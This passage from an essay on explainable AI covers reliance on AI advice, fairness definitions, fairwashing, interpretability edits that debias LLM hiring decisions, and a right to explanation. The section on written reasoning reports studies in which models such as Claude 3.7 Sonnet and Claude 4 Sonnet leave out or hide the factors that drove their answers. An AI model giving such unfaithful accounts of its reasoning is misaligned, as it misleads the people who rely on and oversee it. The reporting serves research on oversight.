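Fok and Weld argue that most of these results are disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Feature attributions show how a model reached its recommendation, but they usually don't let a person check whether it is right. A loan officer who sees that debt added 4 points and a postcode took away 8 still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay.

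They compare the useful cases to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. It may take very long to find a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze is also easy to check. The check can be one-sided, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no legal path exists.

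In support, they list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Of the other 24, there was no such gain in 21, and in the remaining three it occurred even without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They also acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room to reclassify a case that doesn't fit the pattern. A fair test would have independent judges rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone runs the experiment.

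If they are right, explanations can do little to help with many important decisions. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay in five years or a defendant will be arrested again. The loan officer can still check the inputs, for example by comparing the debt figure with the applicant's form, but correct inputs don't guarantee a correct prediction.

### Experiments with language models

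A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked, and the reasons sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional model. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether they included an explanation and whether they linked to sources.

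Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. These findings fit the proposal about verification fairly well, since people can check a source and notice a contradiction.

People might also learn from experience how far to trust a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments in which people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful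 one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

People can learn from a track record, but conversation alone doesn't give them one. A loan officer, for example, gets feedback months or years late, and only about applicants who received a loan.

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37% before they saw the AI's answer, 50% after they saw it and 49% after they saw an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. A second study, with 100 people in five groups, also found that explanations of visual puzzles did not improve accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone.

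The third study used logic questions from the law school test, with 80 people in four groups. ChatGPT-5 provided the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
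| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations did better on both kinds of question and outperformed the model itself. A reader can check a logical argument step by step, which may be why explanations helped here and not with the visual puzzles. But the experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were also logical arguments and helped much less. Perhaps the model's explanations were easier to check, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure that. Each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

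*AutoAnalysis* is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update, and it covers only generative AI. Its October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The pattern resembles that of 2024. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That may be encouraging, but people would make the same gains if they simply deferred more to an AI that outperforms them, as in the invented example. The analysis was also exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

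### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin doubts both post-hoc explanations and the accuracy advantage of black boxes. These doubts lead to the rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A court that did so would risk being misled by the explanations without getting better performance.

Fok and Weld question whether interpretable models improve individual decisions. They cite studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between interpretable models and models with post-hoc explanations. They argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant here, because even a perfectly accurate account of how a model reached its prediction seldom lets a person verify the prediction.

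Much of Rudin's argument is compatible with this reply. Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding single cases with an AI's advice, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will generalise. The people who examine a model before a court or bank adopts it can give everyone else good reasons to believe that it works, so an interpretable model can help meet condition (b) even if the officer never reads the formula. Sometimes the formula also helps her directly because she can see what it leaves out, though she still can't verify that the applicant will repay.

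Another objection is that the rule depends on someone finding out whether an equally accurate readable model exists. A company that sells a black box has little incentive to look for one. The rule would work better if the buyer had to commission a comparison or the seller had to publish one.

### Whether written reasoning can justify trust

A language model's written reasoning could justify trust in its answer in two ways. It could be an argument that the reader can check for herself, in which case it doesn't matter how the model really found the answer. Or it could be evidence of how the model reached the answer, in which case it has to be faithful to that process.

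*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what happens when readers can't easily check the argument. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

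| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This result is more favourable to the reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Arguments for and against the answer seemed to help people most in spotting wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference from seeing no explanation was roughly seven judgements.

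Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 57% of cases, compared with 83% for the argument written afterwards. But a different model wrote that argument, so it could not have recorded how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek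 R1 in about 39%.

The test shows that written reasoning can leave out a decisive factor, but not that the rest of the reasoning is false. It also suggests that the reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it chose an answer because a professor favours it, that is a good reason to check the answer, whereas finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is much weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

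Other studies from 2025 and 2026, which Palod and colleagues cite, found that the correctness of a model's written reasoning correlates only loosely with the correctness of its answer. They also found that a model can answer correctly even when its reasoning doesn't make sense to people. So a reader who finds a mistake in the reasoning can't be sure that the answer is wrong. The companies behind the best-known models also tend to show users a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the step that would have made a reader suspicious.

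Tests that use hints may underestimate how faithful written reasoning is on long problems, where models depend more on writing out their steps. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative. A good result on one model's faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and anyone who relies on written reasoning to justify trust has to repeat the tests for each new model.

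## What explanations show and miss about fairness between groups

A model can be trustworthy in most cases and still treat one ethnic group worse than another. Many researchers expect explanations to reveal this. Whether explanations can do so depends on what "fair" means, because the word covers several properties that a model often can't have all at once.

### Four definitions of fairness

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, sets out the usual definitions. Each concerns a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, such as ethnicity, gender or disability. The table applies the definitions to a bank whose applicants belong to two ethnic groups, A and B.

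| Definition | Requirement | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate | The bank approves the same share of A and B |
| Equal error rates ("equalized odds") | Among people with the same true outcome, every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate | It approves the same share of each group's good borrowers, and the same share of each group's bad ones |
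| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outcomes | Applicants who are alike in relevant ways get similar scores |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person would have got the same outcome as a member of another group | An applicant from B would have got the same score if she had been born into A |

Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed it in 2012, wrote it as a limit:

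> difference in outcome ≤ *L* × difference between the people

Here *L* is a fixed number. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debt, but only one lives in a listed postcode, so their scores differ by 10 points. If the bank counts postcodes as a relevant difference, the definition may allow the gap. If it doesn't, the difference between the applicants counts as 0, and any gap in their scores is unfair. Somebody has to decide which differences are relevant before the formula can be applied.

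Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation. The explanation changes one input and keeps the others constant, while a test of counterfactual fairness changes the protected attribute and everything it influences. For example, if landlords have kept people from group B out of certain areas, an applicant from group B might have lived at a different address and got a higher score if they had been born into group A. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense, because the things modelled as effects of someone's sex or ethnicity may be part of what it means socially to have that sex or ethnicity.

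### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 80 from group A and 60 from group B would repay it. Suppose also that in both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 54 |
| Approved and would not repay | 4 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
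| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 87% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are not, so the model violates demographic parity. To equalise the approval rates by lending more, the bank would have to approve 14 more people from group B. Only 6 of the people it now refuses would repay, so at least 8 of the new borrowers would default and the error rates would no longer match.

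The last row shows another conflict, because an approval is a better sign of repayment for group A than for group B even though the model makes errors at the same rates in both. Popoola and Sheppard summarise the general result that no model can satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration together when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. A model is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group.

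Individual fairness can conflict with demographic parity too. If the bank used a lower cut-off for group B, it could approve an applicant from group B and refuse one from group A with identical finances. Which definition to use depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. Someone who blames the difference on past discrimination in employment may favour demographic parity, while someone who thinks a lender should judge only each applicant's risk may favour equal error rates. Explaining the model cannot resolve that disagreement.

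### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Few ideas in AI ethics appear together as often as explainability and fairness. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, cites a count in which 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also mentioned fairness. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined what researchers think connects them. They started from 1,003 records in September 2022, followed citations from the most relevant ones, and ended with 175 articles published since 2016. They sorted what these articles assert into seven claims:

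1. Explanations help to achieve fairness in some general sense.
2. They enable people to report on formal fairness, meaning fairness by a mathematical definition.
3. They enable people to analyse the sources of formal unfairness.
4. They enable people to mitigate formal unfairness.
5. They inform people's own judgements of fairness.
6. They make people perceive a system as fairer.
7. They enable people to put their own notions of fairness into practice.

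The first claim is too vague to test, and counterexamples are easy to find. A bank can show equal approval rates without explaining anything, and a formula that everyone can read may still be unfair. Claims 5 to 7 are about people's attitudes and values. Claims 2 to 4 are about measurable properties of a model, so the loan formula can serve as a test case for them.

### Reporting unfairness

Ethnicity is not an input to the loan formula. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 10% of A and 60% of B live in listed postcodes. Then 20% of all applicants live in listed postcodes, which is the average used in the earlier attributions.

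Some applicants get at least 50 but less than 60 points from income and debt alone. The refused applicant from the earlier examples is one of them, with exactly 50 before the deduction for her postcode. In this range, the bank approves everyone with an unlisted postcode and refuses everyone else, so it approves 90% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.44. Income and debt can't account for this gap, because everyone in the range would get a loan on those alone.

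Someone who checks the attribution for ethnicity will find that it is zero, because the formula doesn't use ethnicity. Many of the articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed rely on this kind of check, and one calls an algorithm fair if it makes no explicit use of protected features. This idea, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails here because the postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about ethnicity.

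Deck and colleagues conclude that low importance for a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness between groups. The loan formula shows that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because with the invented repayment figures the bank could equalise approval rates by setting a lower cut-off for group B, which would give ethnicity a large influence on decisions. The law may or may not permit this.

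Ignoring ethnicity also involves a moral assumption. Deck and colleagues cite Binns's point that doing so treats differences between groups as the result of personal choices rather than injustice. If people in group B live in listed postcodes because landlords elsewhere turned them away, a formula that uses postcodes but not ethnicity passes on the effects of that discrimination.

For reporting on demographic parity, then, the outcome statistics do the work. The bank only has to know its applicants' ethnicity or estimate it.

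### Analysing where it comes from

The approval rates don't show which part of the model produces the gap. Attributions can help to locate it, as they do in debugging.

Individual attributions don't show the link with ethnicity, because an applicant in a listed postcode gets −8 and an applicant elsewhere gets +2, whichever group they belong to. The investigator has to average the attributions within each group to see it. Suppose members of group A earn 3,600 euros a month on average and have debt of 14.5%, compared with 3,100 euros and 17% in group B.

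| Input | Average attribution, group A | Average attribution, group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.6 | −2.4 | 3 |
| Debt | +0.4 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Listed postcode | +1 | −4 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | −8 | 10 |

Group A averages 49 points and group B averages 39. The postcode deduction accounts for half of the 10-point gap, so there is good reason to examine it first. To check the result, the investigator can remove the deduction and score everyone again. The approval rate in the 50 to 59 point range then rises to 100% in both groups.

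The zero for ethnicity depends on treating the inputs as independent, which Deck and colleagues note that popular methods such as SHAP and LIME often do in practice. A version that accounted for correlations could attribute part of the gap to ethnicity, since knowing only that an applicant belongs to group B lowers the best guess of her score from 47 to 39. Both calculations are legitimate, but the first describes what the formula uses and the second describes what ethnicity predicts. If a report gives the number without naming the method, a regulator could wrongly conclude that ethnicity doesn't predict the score, or that the formula uses ethnicity.

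The table also doesn't show whether the deduction is commercially justified. Answering that requires repayment records. It doesn't show whether the 5 points from income and debt are fair either, because group B could earn less because of discrimination by employers. Some researchers use causal diagrams to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, but Deck and colleagues warn that these diagrams rest on strong assumptions, which may not hold in practice.

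### Mitigating unfairness

Some of the articles propose automatically removing protected attributes when an explanation shows that a model relies on them. This would change nothing at the bank, because ethnicity is already not among the model's inputs. Removing the postcode instead would close the gap among applicants with 50 to 59 points and halve the gap in average scores. If the bank also retrained the model, it would have to compare the approval rates again.

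Removing information can also make a model less fair. Richer students can retake a standardised test and pay for coaching, so the same test score may predict different results at university for different groups. A model that ignores group membership has to apply one rule to everyone, probably the one that fits the majority. Hateful language also differs with the group it targets, and Deck and colleagues cite work in which taking this into account made hate speech detection more accurate and fairer.

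In all these cases an explanation can suggest a change, but someone has to choose a definition of fairness first and measure the outcomes afterwards.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A well-known case of racial bias in a deployed algorithm shows what attributions can miss even when they are correct. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

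The software did not use race. Patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The software was meant to find patients with great health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict the cost of their care. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But it underestimated Black patients' needs, because less money is spent on their care than on that of White patients with the same needs. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for it, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system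 and the way doctors treat Black patients.

A faithful attribution would have shown that earlier costs and diagnoses raised a patient's score. This would probably have reassured the doctors, because sick people tend to have high costs. But it would not have shown whether the model was predicting the right thing, because an attribution only divides a prediction among its inputs.

The two most important facts were what the software was trained to predict and how sick patients of each race were at a given score. Obermeyer and colleagues could find out both because they had the inputs, the predictions, the objective and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers seldom have all of these. Researchers with only the scores and the costs would have found the software fair.

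They then trained three new models in the same way on different targets and compared the patients above the 97th percentile. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients chosen for their conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen for total cost. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

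Doctors did little to correct the bias, although they could individually consider patients with scores above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

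Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the team was working with the developer on a remedy, and that Obermeyer wanted companies to run basic audits before using such products on patients. Later work suggests these audits may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that could identify the less biased target using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

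A poor target can also make an extra input harmful. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. She is more likely to be arrested again, but may be less likely to commit another crime. If so, a model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests better but crimes worse.

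They prove that, for a simple class of models, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, once the other inputs are known, that input is related to the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. The rule is hard to apply because the true outcome is often unknown. To test it on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who would go on to commit a crime. The bank can apply the rule more easily if it records who fails to repay. If it only records whose debts it passed to a collection agency, and its staff are quicker to do this in listed postcodes, the deduction could look justified when it isn't.

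### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company can also deliberately hide discrimination by adjusting a model, or choosing how to explain it, so that popular post-hoc methods produce harmless-looking explanations. Researchers call this "fairwashing" and have demonstrated it for SHAP and LIME. Deck and colleagues report the same weakness in small models that imitate a larger one. They also report that some methods conceal the role of a protected attribute even when nobody intends it.

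Equally accurate models may have different explanations, so a company with several to choose from could adopt the one whose explanations look best, without manipulating anything. The people who produce a fairness report make many such choices, and its readers usually can't check them.

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. The evidence supports this for an auditor who sees only explanations or can query the model only from outside. Explanations can still help her find faults, even if they can't rule them out, as is also true of a language model's written reasoning. For example, an attribution might show that a hiring model penalises membership of a women's chess club.

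An auditor should not treat the company's own explanations as evidence of fairness. She can compare decisions between groups, change inputs and rerun the system, and check what outcome it predicts and how the company recorded that outcome. She should run these tests on the system the company actually uses, because a company that can tailor explanations to an auditor might also show her a different model. Explanations are most useful when she produces them herself and uses them to decide what to test next.

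### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Even explanations that aren't meant to mislead can serve one group worse than another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity, or how closely an explanatory model matches the original, separately for each group. It tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the average.

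Suppose an explanatory model of the loan model leaves out postcodes and approves everyone whose income and debt give at least 50 points. Among applicants with 50 to 59 points, it matches the loan model's decisions for 90% of group A and 40% of group B. If four-fifths of these applicants belong to group A, the average fidelity is 80%, which hides how badly the explanation fits group B. The explanation also suggests that the bank approves both groups at the same rate, when the real approval rates are 50 percentage points apart.

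Balagopalan and colleagues prove that these two problems are connected:

> gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error for A − average error for B

The gap is the difference in approval rates. An error counts as positive if the explanation approves someone the model refuses, and as negative in the opposite case. Here the explanation's gap is 0 and the model's is 50, a difference of −50. The average errors are 10 and 60, which also gives a difference of −50. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an explanation can be less accurate for group B and still give the right impression of demographic parity. An auditor should therefore check both the share of errors and their direction.

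Training the explanatory model to do well for every group reduced the differences in fidelity but didn't eliminate them. In a simulation, larger differences could lead to less accurate decisions about some groups. The simplest remedy is to report fidelity for each group instead of one average.

Popoola and Sheppard also ask whether the explanations differ unfairly between groups. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group and both get a loan, but in the explanations, debt counts more heavily against one applicant and income counts more heavily in favour of the other. They propose, as a general rule, that among people who are alike in all relevant ways, explanations should have the same distribution in every group.

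The loan formula breaks this rule if only income and debt are relevant, because among applicants with the same finances, 60% of group B but only 10% of group A get −8 for their postcode. If postcodes are relevant too, the formula complies. So the rule, like individual fairness, depends on a judgement about which features are relevant. Explanations can also differ between groups because the model assesses the groups differently or because the explanation method fits one group worse. These causes call for different repairs, and comparing fidelity between the groups helps to distinguish them.

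### Changing a language model's hiring decisions from the inside

In most of these cases, people discovered unfairness by looking at outcomes and, at best, used explanations to find its source. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also used knowledge of a model's internals to remove unfairness. They asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. All the models had instructions not to discriminate.

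In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Then the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

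Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the demographic signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It gave neutral-sounding justifications for both decisions.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the internal numbers, or activations, of four open models while these read the CVs. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on short artificial texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
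2. Take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race in the model.
3. When the model reads a real CV, move its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups.

If one group averaged 4 along the race direction and the other averaged 2, the researchers would set every activation to 3. The rest of the computation could then no longer tell the groups apart along that direction. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

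The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the CVs mentioned alumni groups of historically Black or mainly White colleges but contained no names, a case where deleting names would not have helped. It worked there even though the researchers had derived the race direction from other texts.

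This is good evidence that people can change a model's outcomes with only partial knowledge of its internals. But the study covered only two racial groups and two genders, the CVs mostly came without detailed job descriptions, and the edit requires access to the model's internals. The study also didn't explain what caused the gaps, which stayed about the same size when the researchers removed all the diversity-related phrases from one company's description.

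### What later studies found

The direction of the gaps has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for names associated with Black or White people. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants. None of the later models significantly favoured White applicants. Some favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and others, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no significant gap.

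These results come only from counting decisions, which the models had to give in one word, and the prompts contained little about the company. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in models that had looked fair on simple prompts, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold in a real recruitment system. Instructions seem no more dependable elsewhere. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting even when told to disregard names and gender.

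One likely source is post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model to human instructions and preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models that they could compare before and after post-training, it had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

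That comparison is strong evidence about which stage is responsible for the penalty, but weaker evidence about what in that stage causes it. In the one family of models with fully open training data, texts that advocate equality mentioned disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This may explain the penalty, but Wang and colleagues did not test that by changing the data and retraining a model.

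*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. One model suggests features that might affect another model's decisions, and the method then varies each feature and checks whether the reasoning cites it. On loan applications, adding a sentence that linked the applicant to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The method also found influences that earlier studies hadn't looked for, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Whether such an influence is unfair depends on the job or the loan.

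A model can also make equal decisions across groups while still distinguishing them internally. In the preliminary paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names and found no gap in approvals. Yet they could reverse nearly all of certain decisions by strengthening the internal difference between the groups and adding it back. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found demographic differences in how models internally represent people's abilities, even where behavioural tests detected none.

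Such a model is not obviously unfair. Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference at 5 to 40 times its normal strength, which shows that the model could use the information, not that it does. But they also found that rewording the prompt or training the model slightly further could produce unequal decisions. The internal difference is therefore better understood as a warning that fair behaviour may not last, which fits what Karvonen and Marks saw when they added a company description.

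Editing a model's internals doesn't reliably make it fairer in every setting. *DSO* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind reduced gender bias in language models only modestly and made them perform worse, and that a method which learns where to intervene did better. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, compressing the direction that represented gender made the model's internal states more alike, but its recommendations for women and men differed more than before. So anyone who edits a model to make it fairer has to compare its decisions across groups again afterwards.

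## Explanations for the person a decision is about

An auditor can compare a bank's refusal rates between groups, but an applicant the bank refused knows only her own case. She may want four things from an explanation, and each requires different information.

| Goal | What she needs to know | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| To judge the decision | What counted, and how much | Her postcode cost her 10 points, and she would have got the loan without the deduction |
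| To contest it | Whether the bank had its facts right, and why it thinks the rule is justified | The address on her file, and the bank's case for deducting points for it |
| To change a future result | Which changes within her reach would be enough | An income of about 4,667 euros a month |
| To be treated with respect | The bank's true reasons | An honest answer, even if she can do nothing with it |

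An explanation can serve one of these goals but not another. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. The applicant could know how the formula produced her score of 40 but not why the bank deducts points for postcodes, so she would have no rationale to argue against.

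The fourth goal doesn't depend on what the person does with the reasons. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Similarly, Sarid and Ben-Zvi claim in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that public agencies respect people's agency partly by giving them adequate reasons.

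### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". By this she means three abilities: having a say in what an institution's rules are, holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and adapting to the rules in order to reach one's own goals. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities, because nobody ever tells him the charge against him or the rules of the court. The argument has five steps:

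1. People have a right to something from decision-makers if it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, or can avoid only by giving up something as important as credit or work.
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten it.
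4. People who don't know the rules can only guess how to satisfy or challenge them, so protecting the interest normally takes explanations.
5. Decision-makers can provide these at a tolerable cost.

The fourth step needs the most defence, since evidence of wrongdoing might be as useful as an explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Most people with the same evidence but without a lawyer for a father would not have complained, because they wouldn't have known what the test was supposed to measure or whether that was worth measuring.

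Vredenburgh therefore thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people criticise the rule or show that someone has misapplied it. A causal explanation gives the rule and what generally causes the result the rule rewards. The bank might tell applicants that it rewards low debt because people with lower debts are more likely to repay. This is a claim about borrowers, so it differs from a counterfactual explanation, which is a claim about the model.

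The fifth step faces a dilemma, because simple explanations may leave out what a particular person needs, while ones tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and give people access to free experts to help them apply the rules to their own cases. Even general descriptions can be useful. An algorithm the Australian government used to find people who had been overpaid welfare treated their yearly income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. As a result, it wrongly sent debt notices to many people with seasonal work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

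### Objections to a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that in most cases there is no such right, because an explanation is superfluous, impossible to get, or a worse way of getting what people really want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare to support a right.

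The rarity of unjustified decisions seems a weak objection, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are. An audit of refusal rates would never find a mistyped postcode. The applicant is probably the only person who would recognise the error at a glance, but she can do so only if someone tells her that her postcode affected the decision. The objection is stronger for discrimination against a whole group, which a regulator can find more easily by auditing all the decisions.

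Cordasco et al. argue that explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true to the decision and open to independent checking. In some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance, because the people deciding discover what matters as they go. Requiring full explanations would make these decisions worse, so Cordasco et al. conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular cases. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations that the moral arguments require.

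How much these objections matter depends on the decision. A committee choosing a theatre's artistic director may not know what it is looking for until it meets the candidates. A bank deciding on a loan has a fixed criterion, repayment, and someone has chosen the inputs and the cut-off. The bank can therefore state its rule and its reasons even if it uses a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow, though it may still struggle to explain an individual score.

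Vredenburgh makes some allowance for this. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people have no chance of understanding how to comply. She would accept more abstract explanations when it distributes benefits, such as jobs, as long as everyone competing is equally well informed. She also concedes that a right to explanation achieves little without a right to appeal.

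### Recourse

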